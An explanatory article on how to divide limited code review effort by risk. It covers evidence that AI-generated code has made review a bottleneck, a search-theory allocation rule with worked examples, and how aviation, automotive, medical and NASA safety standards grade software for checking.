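# Allocating scarce review attention by risk across a large software system

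## What is review attention, and why is there too little of it?

Review attention is the time and care that people, or paid runs of an AI model, can spend checking code. Software teams rarely have enough of it to read everything closely, and the shortage has grown since AI tools began to write code in bulk. A company with a large system therefore has to choose which parts and edits to read closely, which to skim, and which to leave unread.

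### How an edit reaches users

The code of a large system sits in a repository, which stores every file and a history of who changed it and when. Developers normally edit a copy of the code rather than the running product. They then propose a change, which is one edit or a set of related edits that others can look at before it joins the shared code. GitHub, the best-known repository host, calls a proposed change a pull request, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls it a diff.

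Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to change how the site calculates delivery charges. The developer rewrites forty lines, adds a short description of the change, and asks a colleague to review it. In code review, the colleague reads the changed lines, leaves comments next to them, and then accepts the change, rejects it or waits for a better version. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to code inspection, a heavier procedure in which people with defined roles met to go through the code.

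Automated tests run alongside human review. Each test is a small program that gives the code a known input and compares the output with the right answer, for instance that a two-kilogram parcel to Norway costs what the price list shows. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Once the tests pass and the reviewer approves, the developer merges the change into the shared code, and the company releases it in stages. A few servers or users get the new version first (engineers call this a canary release), and the rest get it if the error logs show no problems. Otherwise, engineers restore the old version. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Meta. A fault that gets through these checks can cause a production incident, which is a failure serious enough for the company to record and investigate.

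A company that wants more testing can rent more computers. Human review is harder to expand, because it takes a person who can read the change and knows the surrounding system well enough to see how the change will affect it.

Newman and colleagues list finding defects as one purpose of review, along with improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team informed and spreading ownership of the code. Review also creates accountability, since a second person has put their name to the change. But deciding where to spend scarce attention is mostly about defects, because the harm from a missed defect depends heavily on where it is, whereas a junior developer can learn from a review of almost any file.

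### Criticality and risk

A component's criticality is how much harm its failure would cause, however likely that failure is. Its risk is that harm multiplied by the chance of failure.

Suppose a car's software contains a braking routine that engineers edit once a year. Each edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a harmful fault, which would cost $50 million in injuries and recalls. The carmaker also runs a web page that its staff edit 500 times a year. Each of those edits has a 1 in 50 chance of introducing a fault, which would cost $2,000 in lost orders. The braking routine is far more critical, but the web page carries more risk over the year, $20,000 compared with $5,000, because staff edit it so often. For a single edit, the braking routine carries more risk, $5,000 compared with $40. Anyone who ranks code by risk therefore has to state whether they mean the risk of a component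 over some period or the risk of a single change.

### How much more code there is

Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of significant lines of code in each human-landed change (landing is Meta's word for merging) rose by 105.9% over one year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents, programs that take a task and write, run and correct code with little supervision. If both averages hold for the same developers, each now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta's engineers use these numbers to justify building a system that approves some low-risk changes automatically, so they had a reason to emphasize the growth. But Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites similar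 growth in data from DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, where the median pull request grew by 64%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer than raw volume to showing whether review is what delays work. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used data from Jellyfish, whose platform tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in outcomes at adopting firms with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. The comparison is fair only if outcomes in both groups would have changed similarly without adoption. They argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different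 amounts, for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth.

After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work, which they measured by the tasks that teams closed in Jira, a program for tracking work. They could rule out a rise larger than 12%. They identify code review as the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes had to go back for revision.

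The paper's 14 November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) gives the new figures in the blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and most are larger than before. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while the time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Closed tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result. Firms also moved labour from coding, where it fell by 22.7%, to review, where it rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

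On those estimates, review labour grew about as fast as the code. The typical firm in the sample seems to have kept reading the code, which caused delays and left fewer hours for writing it. This surprised Woodruff, who had written that same week that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving changes as a formality. Woodruff withdrew that claim after reading the paper, but still has two doubts. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages, on which the paper has no data.

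Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might expect. Woodruff notes that in the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, so the capacity to review any part of a system depends on how many people understand that part. In the economists' simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, compared with a rise of 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. There is reason for some suspicion of a five-year projection from a model, but it explains why managers are keen to speed up review by any means available.

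*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that the gains from AI shrink between written code and released software. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Since 0.25 is fairly close to zero, more AI output adds rather little without more human effort.

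### What the shortage does to reviewers

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available. They then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on changes, and got 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said, keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now gave a less thorough review than they wanted to more often than before, and 19% said they did so less often. The median respondent spends six to ten hours a week reviewing. Houck, citing earlier research, reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their working time on review, which is under three hours of a forty-hour week.

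AI review is an obvious remedy, but its widespread use at this company had not eliminated the backlog. Of the survey's respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Most thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, an explanation the interviews support. AI review may still help with the backlog, since a survey taken at one moment cannot show how the same people would have coped without it.

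Several reviewers used the author's seniority and track record to decide how closely to review a change, but that works poorly when they cannot tell how much of the change the author wrote or even read. One interviewee now feels that "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", as though an intern had written it. In the survey, though, 57% of respondents reported being selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% reported assessing a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it.

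These are self-reports from a single company, and only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers. Records of what reviewers actually did give a less consistent picture. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents became active there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like the skimming Newman's interviewees complained of. But the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agents changed in the same way, and Awan concludes that a wider trend in software development is the cause. Neither group's reviews match the slower, more heavily commented ones that Chen and Stratton found, perhaps because the studies observed different kinds of organisation.

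*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a third pattern. After developers adopted AI coding tools, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review, while the revert rate, the share of merged changes that developers later undo, held steady. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, because the same rate applied to many more changes means more reverts in total, and the rate misses faults that nobody has noticed.

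### Should people be reading all of this?

In an August 2026 essay, Houck grants that AI should take over the routine parts of review, and blames much of the burden on old bad habits, such as oversized changes and missing descriptions. But Houck worries about what companies will lose if they treat review purely as a search for defects and then automate it. Reviews are also where teams share knowledge, build joint ownership and show junior engineers how experienced ones think. Houck concludes that people should keep reviewing but reserve their attention for high-risk changes.

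Laycock (2026) replied in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, accepts nearly all the benefits Houck lists but asks why teams wait for a finished change before seeking them. Someone who wants to teach a junior engineer can program with them. A team that wants to agree on the architecture can design together at a whiteboard, then write automated checks that fail when later code breaks the agreed rules. People would then review only fundamental changes of architecture, sensitive security boundaries, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team is unsure about.

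The survey by Newman and colleagues favours Laycock on teaching, since 62% of respondents agreed that review now feels less like a chance to mentor and 19% disagreed. It gives Houck some support on keeping up with the codebase. Respondents split almost evenly on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up, and some interviewees were reluctant to automate review because reading changes is how they know what is happening in the product.

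Laycock's position is harder to defend when it comes to defects. Good design sessions don't guarantee that an agent's code matches the design, and automated checks catch only the problems someone wrote them to catch. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. However, the team noticed this only after merging the fix, so any review it received had missed the problem too.

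Houck and Laycock both want people to review the dangerous changes, which assumes that somebody can identify those changes beforehand. Many developers doubt it. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread. The survey also found that 45% considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an obvious interest in that answer.

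## How should a fixed review budget be divided in principle?

Even if a company knew how much harm each part of its system was likely to cause, it would still have to decide how many hours to spend reviewing each part. In *On the testing resource allocation problem*, Pietrantuono (2020) surveyed 68 studies of how to divide testing effort among components and pointed out that ranking components by how fault-prone they are leaves open how much effort each one should get. A better answer comes from the older problem of how a navy should divide its time when searching for submarines.

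### Eight hours for three components

A hypothetical online shop has eight hours of review to divide among three components. The risk, or expected loss from undetected defects over the next year, is $100,000 for the payment code, $20,000 for the product search, and $2,000 for an internal sales report.

Suppose also that each hour of review removes about 39% of the loss remaining in a component. The first hour on the payment code then saves about $39,000, the second about $24,000, and the eighth only about $1,200. Such diminishing returns are plausible for review, because people find the conspicuous defects early and then spend more and more of their time rereading code they have already checked.

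With no review at all, the expected loss is $122,000. The table compares four ways of spending the eight hours.

| Split | Payment code | Product search | Sales report | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 0 hours | $14,100 |
| In proportion to loss | 6.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.1 hours | $16,000 |
| Everything on the largest loss | 8 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | $23,800 |
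| Equal | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | $32,200 |

Using all eight review hours on the payment code cuts the loss there to $1,800 but leaves the other $22,000 of loss unchanged. The eighth hour saves $1,200, but it would have saved $7,900 as the first hour on the product search.

### The rule

Let Lᵢ be the expected loss in component i, tᵢ the hours of review it gets, and aᵢ the speed at which review works there. After tᵢ hours, a fraction exp(−aᵢtᵢ) of the loss remains. In the shop, aᵢ is 0.5 per hour for every component, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, which is why an hour removes 39%. The task is to choose the hours that minimise

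L₁ exp(−a₁t₁) + L₂ exp(−a₂t₂) + L₃ exp(−a₃t₃)

when the hours must add up to the budget T and none can be negative.

At any moment, more review of component i reduces the loss at a rate of aᵢLᵢ exp(−aᵢtᵢ) per hour. Suppose this rate were higher for the product search than for the payment code. Moving ten minutes from one to the other would then lower the total, so the split could not have been the best one. It follows that at the best split, every component that gets any review has the same rate of return. Call that rate λ (lambda). Setting aᵢLᵢ exp(−aᵢtᵢ) equal to λ and solving for tᵢ gives (1/aᵢ) ln(aᵢLᵢ/λ), where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes out negative if aᵢLᵢ is smaller than λ, which means that even the first minute on that component would return less than the time does elsewhere. Such a component gets nothing, so the full rule is

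tᵢ = max(0, (1/aᵢ) ln(aᵢLᵢ/λ)).

λ can be found by starting with a high value and lowering it until the hours add up to T. In the shop, λ is about 3.03 in thousands of dollars, so the last bit of review time is worth about $3,030 an hour. A manager who can buy a little more review for less than that should buy it. The sales report's aᵢLᵢ is only 0.5 × 2 = 1, well below 3.03.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the procedure as gradually lowering the minimum rate of return required for effort. In the shop, the first 3.2 hours go to the payment code. By then its rate of return has fallen to that of the product search, and the manager should divide each further hour equally between the two. The sales report gets review time only if the budget exceeds 12.4 hours.

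This means nobody needs to know the total budget in advance. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, notes a similar result for submarine searches. If searchers find nothing and then receive extra time, the best use of it leads to the same overall allocation as if they had known about the extra time from the start.

### Where the rule comes from

The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the rule for the US Navy's antisubmarine research group. Koopman described the results in a 1946 Navy report and published a revised treatment in a journal article, Koopman (1957). In the simplest version, a submarine is in one of two regions with known probabilities, and the searcher has a limited length of track to divide between them. The probability that the submarine is in a region corresponds to expected loss in the shop.

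Engler derives the exponential by assuming that the search is random. A searcher who moves about a region at random increasingly crosses water that is already covered, so each extra mile adds less to the chance of detection. Engler defends this assumption as realistic even for planned searches, because navigational errors make any search partly random. A reviewer who follows calls from file to file probably covers code in a similarly patchy way.

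Iida (1984) studied a version closer to code review, in which each box has its own detection rate and its own reward for finding the target there. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) lists successful uses of the theory, including the searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken nuclear submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. It is a short account for readers comfortable with calculus, while the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) is subtitled "A Simplified Explanation".

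### What follows for review

Under this rule, a manager assigns the next hour of review by how much it would save. That depends on the component's risk, how much review it has already had, and how quickly review works there. A team that looks only at risk can easily over-review its most dangerous code. In the proportional split, the payment code gets 6.6 hours, after which more review there saves only about $1,900 an hour, while reviewing the product search would still save about $5,200 an hour.

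Pietrantuono gives a larger example, dividing 100 days of testing among five components of a real homeland security system, with hypothetical figures for their faults. The best split finds 366 of an expected 592 faults, while a split by component size finds 351 and an equal split finds 343. One component has 102 expected faults but gets the least time, less than ten days, because testing finds its faults most slowly. Another gets almost fifteen days despite having only 78 expected faults. The best split finds only about 4% more faults than the split by size, so careful optimisation matters much less here than in the shop, where the largest loss is fifty times the smallest.

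Code that is slow to review may be better checked another way. Suppose the shop's payment code is so tangled that reviewers work through it at a tenth of the normal speed, with an aᵢ of 0.05. The best split still gives it about six of the eight hours, but those hours remove only about $26,000 of its $100,000 expected loss. If automated tests would halve the loss for the same money, the shop should buy the tests instead. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification costs more, but it might be worth the price for a small, critical routine.

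The exponential formula also implies that enough reading would remove all the loss, which is too optimistic. Some faults appear only when thousands of people use a system at once, and a reviewer could read the code for a week without seeing them. L should therefore include only the loss that reading can prevent, and the rest needs another kind of check. For a high-risk change, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests combining static analysis (programs that inspect code without running it), tests, security checks, review by the code's owners and a canary release, while a low-risk change to documentation may need far less.

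The rule also makes it rational to leave some code unread. An hour on the sales report would save about $790, which could well be more than the reviewer's hour costs. But the shop has only eight hours of review, and an hour saves far more on the other two components. *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) applied the same mathematics to ten software modules, weighted by importance, with 50,000 working hours of testing to distribute. The best solution still gave some modules no testing.

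### Where the model is too simple

Real review time may not have smoothly diminishing returns. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) found the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other uses, and extended Koopman's theory to other curves. The rule of equal returns still holds whenever each extra hour is worth less than the one before. It can fail when the first hours are worth less than later ones, which is common in review because people must understand unfamiliar code before they can see what is wrong with it.

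Suppose the shop's reviewers need two hours to understand a component before they find anything. The formula's split of 5.6 and 2.4 hours now leaves an expected loss of $34,900. Spending all eight hours on the payment code leaves $27,000, because nobody has to learn a second component. Search theorists have the same difficulty when moving between regions takes time, and Richardson listed it among the problems still intractable in 1986. A team with little time would probably do better to give each reviewer fewer and longer assignments than the formula implies, or to choose people who already know the code.

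The model also assumes that reviewing one component does not change the value of reviewing another. But suppose a developer has copied the same faulty date calculation into two components. Whoever finds it in the first can correct both, which makes reviewing the second much less valuable. Cox (2009) argues more generally in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems* that when the benefits of different safety measures are uncertain but correlated, working down a priority list is inconsistent with choosing the set of measures that does the most good. This problem is easy to overlook, and 36 of the 68 studies in Pietrantuono's survey used no model of how a system's components fit together.

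Adding up the losses is also a simplification. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) instead maximises the chance that the finished software works, and under that goal an extra defect can make a module a worse choice to test. In its example, when one module has 24 remaining defects and another has 15, the best choice is to test the first. If the first has 25, the best choice is to test the second, because removing one defect improves a module's chance of working less when many others remain. A team that cares about total damage can reasonably add up losses as the shop does, but a team whose system must complete a single mission without failing may need a different calculation.

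Most methods in this field have been used little on real projects. Pietrantuono found that 61 of the 68 studies evaluated a method that nobody was using in practice.

### What happens when a loss estimate is wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that the company knows its losses. Some of its estimates will be badly wrong, whatever method it uses. Suppose everything else stays the same, but the shop's sales report turns out to send customers' names and addresses to an outside partner, so that its expected loss is really $40,000 and not $2,000.

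The shop still spends 5.6 hours on the payment code, 2.4 on the product search and none on the report. It believes it has left an expected loss of $14,100, but the true figure is $52,100. If it had known the truth, it would have spent about 4.4, 1.1 and 2.5 hours, and left $34,100. Even an equal split, which ignores the estimates, would have left a smaller loss of $42,200.

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that search theory in general has this weakness. A plan that is optimal given the searchers' beliefs can have a lower true chance of success than some other plan at every moment of the search. No one can construct a plan that is certain to maximise the true chance without knowing where the target is. Hong also shows that the true chance of success still approaches certainty as the search continues, as long as the searchers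 have not ruled out the target's location. Similarly, the shop's mistake costs less as review time increases. Compared with the best split, it costs $18,000 with eight hours of review and about $4,000 with twenty-four, although a company with three times its current review time would have little need to ration it.

Small errors do much less damage. When Huang and Lyu raised the estimated number of faults in one module by 40%, the module's best allocation rose by only 12%, from 6,254 hours to 7,011. This is because the logarithm in the formula turns a large proportional change in the loss into a modest change in hours. The dangerous errors are those that wrongly put a component below the threshold, since it then gets no hours. In the shop, the threshold is an expected loss of about $6,050, so the sales report gets no hours whether the estimate is $2,000 or $6,000.

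Errors in the two directions also differ in cost. If the shop had believed that the report's expected loss was $40,000 when it was really $2,000, it would have wasted two and a half hours there, and the total loss would have been $9,200 higher than necessary, about half the cost of the opposite mistake. Both mistakes cost much more than the $1,900 difference between the best split and a split in proportion to loss, so a manager with spare time should probably check the loss estimates rather than refine the formula.

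Accounting for uncertainty in the estimate does not always solve the problem. If the shop's engineers are 90% sure that the report's expected loss is $2,000 but allow a 10% chance that it is $40,000, they should put the average, $5,800, into the formula. This is still below the threshold, so the report gets no review. That is correct under the model's assumptions, but the model includes only the benefit of removing defects. An hour spent reading the report might also reveal that it handles customers' addresses, and the shop could use that knowledge every time it divided its review hours afterwards. If nobody reads the report, the $2,000 estimate may go uncorrected until something goes wrong. This is the main argument for reviewing a random sample of the code that the rule would leave unreviewed.

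## How do safety standards decide which software gets the most checking?

Engineers who build aircraft and cars were checking some software more thoroughly than the rest long before AI wrote any code. They judge how much harm a piece of software could do if it failed, without estimating losses in dollars, and assign it one of a few grades, called assurance levels. A safety standard then sets the minimum checking for each level. There is no fixed budget to divide, so a manufacturer that doubles the amount of critical software in an aircraft has to pay for roughly twice as much checking.

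### From a failure to a level

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Regulators accept it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, and nearly all manufacturers use it.

Before anyone looks at code, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions and consider how each could fail. A function can stop working, work incorrectly, or operate when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* that stopping is often the least dangerous of these failures.

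Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after landing and press the aircraft onto its wheels so that the brakes work better. The aircraft would need more runway if they failed to rise, but it could crash if they rose in flight. Engineers classify a failure by its worst effect, so they rate spoiler failure as catastrophic and assign Level A to the software that controls the spoilers. The software that plays films to passengers gets Level E because its failure would not affect safety.

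| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work | 26 | 2 |
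| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Regulators also set a tolerable frequency for each severity of failure. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a major one once in 100,000. Rushby gives a derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures per aircraft. Each can then occur no more than once in a billion hours if the expected total over the fleet's life is to be about one.

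The level depends only on the harm a failure could cause, so it measures criticality and not risk, which also depends on how likely the failure is. The level is assigned to the whole component, so even a harmless-looking one-line edit to Level A software must meet Level A's objectives.

### What a higher level adds

An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate with evidence, for instance that the source code does what its detailed requirements specify. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level, so developers can't trade one objective for another.

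The largest jump, 36 objectives, comes between Levels D and C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found that the case for Level D software rests on two main claims: that the high-level requirements correctly reflect what the aircraft needs, and that the finished program satisfies them. Testing can support the second claim, so no Level D objective requires anyone to read the source code. From Level C upwards, developers must also check the detailed requirements, the design and the code.

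Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but many more of them require independence, which means that the person who verifies an item cannot be the person who wrote it. At Level C, all five independent objectives concern quality assurance, which confirms that the team followed its own plans, so programmers may formally verify their own code. At Levels B and A, someone else must confirm that the code meets its detailed requirements, although Timothy Budden notes in CrossTalk (2003), a US defence software journal, that a tool can provide equivalent independence.

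Review time in the shop example rose smoothly with expected loss, but under DO-178C checking increases in steps. The standard first adds things to check, then changes who checks them. Nothing in DO-178C shows that the steps are in the right places. Holloway and Graydon looked for an explanation of why the Level D objectives are enough for Level D software, and found none in the standard or its supporting documents.

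### How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code

The levels also differ in test coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Suppose the spoiler software contains this rule: if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning, and the engines are at idle, raise the spoilers. The whole rule is a decision, and each of its three parts is a condition. The table shows four tests of it.

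| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Engines at idle | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone does that, because it makes the program run the instruction to raise the spoilers. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) calls statement coverage a minimal requirement at best.

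Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out true in at least one test and false in another. Tests 1 and 4 achieve this. But they would also pass if the rule left out both wheel conditions and checked only the engines. That program would raise the spoilers in flight whenever the pilot throttled back to idle.

Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 3 show the same effect for the spinning wheels, and tests 1 and 4 for the engines. The program that ignored the wheels would fail test 2.

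A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. For the spoilers, that means four tests instead of eight. For a decision with 36 conditions, it means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in five Level A systems. However, about 81% of the 20,256 logical expressions in those systems had only one condition, and for those the MC/DC required at Level A adds nothing to decision coverage.

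MC/DC still misses some errors. The four tests would pass if the programmer had written "exactly one of" the two wheel conditions where the rule needs "at least one of" them. In a normal landing the wheels are bearing weight and spinning, so both conditions are true and the spoilers would stay down. A tester working from the requirements would surely try a normal landing, which is a good reason to write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to measure them.

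Programmers can also make MC/DC easier to satisfy by restructuring the program. Gay, Rajan and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* that this can "cheat" the measure. Suppose the programmer works out the two wheel conditions on one line, stores the answer, and combines it with the engine condition on the next line. Each line now has only two inputs. A tester can satisfy MC/DC for both lines with three tests, only one of which has weight on the wheels. In that test the engines are above idle, so the spoilers stay down anyway, and all three tests would pass even if the program ignored the weight sensor. NASA advises engineers to avoid the problem by rewriting requirements without such combined conditions where they can.

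Even complete test coverage doesn't show that the requirements are right. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, an analysis of the standard's previous edition, Daniels (2014) cites a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. Its software correctly followed requirements that proved unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Daniels finds the same pattern in most of the computer-related airliner incidents in a published list.

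### How carmakers grade a hazard

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. QM, for quality management, ranks below A and means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Engineers grade a hazard by rating three things. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure, from E1 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, measures how many drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. The table gives the grades for S3 hazards.

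| Exposure | C1: at least 99% could avoid harm | C2: 90% to 99% could | C3: fewer than 90% could |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | A |
| E2: under 1% of driving time | QM | A | B |
| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E4: over 10% | B | C | D |

Suppose an electric steering motor could turn the front wheels sharply without a command from the driver. On a fast road with oncoming traffic, this could cause a fatal head-on collision, so the severity is S3. Many people spend over a tenth of their driving time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. Few drivers could correct the steering in time, so the controllability is C3, and the hazard gets ASIL D.

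The engineers repeat this for other situations. In a car park at walking pace, the same fault would probably cause light injuries at worst, and almost any driver could stop in time. Each step down in severity lowers the grade by one step, and a hazard rated S1, E4 and C1 gets only QM. The steering must meet the highest grade that any situation produces, which is D.

The design can change the grade. If the motor were too weak to overpower the driver's hands, 99% of drivers might be able to hold the car straight. That would make the controllability C1 and lower the grade from D to B. The software would then need much less checking, but somebody must be able to defend the 99% estimate.

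Each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a tenfold difference in how often a fault would lead to harm, so one letter in the ASIL grade represents about a tenfold difference in the expected harm if the fault occurs. This makes an ASIL closer to a measure of risk than a DO-178C level is. But exposure measures how common a driving situation is, not how often the software fails, and the grade still leaves out how likely the code is to be faulty.

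The ASIL then determines which methods ISO 26262 recommends, including review methods. At ASIL A, the standard highly recommends a walk-through, in which the author takes colleagues through the code. From ASIL B upwards, it highly recommends formal inspection. It highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D. A carmaker may use other methods but has to justify them.

### Splitting a grade between two components

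Checking a large program to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows carmakers to share a safety requirement between two components, which is called ASIL decomposition. In the steering example, a main controller could calculate how hard the motor should turn. A separate monitor could compare the result with what the driver is doing and cut the power if the two don't match. Each component must be able to prevent the hazard without the other.

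The carmaker can then develop both components to ASIL B, one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other to QM. If QM counts as zero, A as one, B as two, C as three and D as four, every permitted split of D adds up to four. Companies often give the high grade to a small monitor that people can check thoroughly, and a low one to the large, complicated controller.

The arithmetic works only if the two components fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a dangerous steering command. If the misses are independent, both components miss it one time in a million. But if both rely on the same speed sensor, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a sensor fault makes both miss the command, the chance of a joint miss rises to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The standard therefore requires an analysis of anything that could make both components fail together,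 such as a shared power supply, a common library or one mistaken requirement.

It is hard to show that systems will fail independently when their engineers think alike. Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ, also writing in CrossTalk, objects to combining dissimilar systems to make a safety-critical one. He argues that designers tend to make the same mistakes, and that lower-grade systems disagree and fail more often, which makes the combined system less reliable.

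Components with different grades often run on one computer. A QM program that displays the radio station might write to the wrong part of memory and corrupt the steering controller's data, or get stuck in a loop and use up all the processor time. ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, meaning a fault in a lower-graded component cannot make a higher-graded one fail. Engineers usually achieve this by partitioning, in which the hardware and operating system confine each program to its own memory and give it a fixed share of processor time. Without that protection, the radio software would have to meet the steering controller's grade.

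DO-178C follows the same principle. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction shows that developers who use partitioning must verify its integrity even at Level D. A low grade is safe only if a barrier separates the low-graded code from everything important, so the barrier itself needs checking to a high standard. Most business software has weaker barriers. In a typical web application, many modules share the same memory and database access, so a careless edit to a "low-risk" report could still bring down the checkout.

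### Other standards, and a programme with limited staff

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The higher the level, the more independent the system's assessors must be. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, puts software in class A if its failure could not create an unacceptable risk of injury, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. When choosing the class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail. A firm therefore can't argue that its infusion pump needs less checking because its programmers are careful, but it can argue that something outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, would prevent the harm.

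All these standards set a minimum for each grade and leave the manufacturer to find the staff. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation programme, which gives a second opinion on the software for major missions, is closer to the position of a software company with too few reviewers, because its analysts cannot examine everything. The programme therefore scores what each mission's software has to do on two scales, the impact of a failure and its likelihood. Complicated or novel software scores higher for likelihood. For a Mars rover, the software that controls the landing would normally rank far above the software that compresses photographs. Analysts later score individual components in a similar way to decide where to look first.

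NASA's ranking measures risk because it includes likelihood, while a DO-178C level measures only criticality. A ranking can make better use of a small staff, but unlike a level, it doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of checking. A component near the bottom of NASA's list may get no independent analysis, although its developers still have to test it.

### Why should more checking mean fewer failures?

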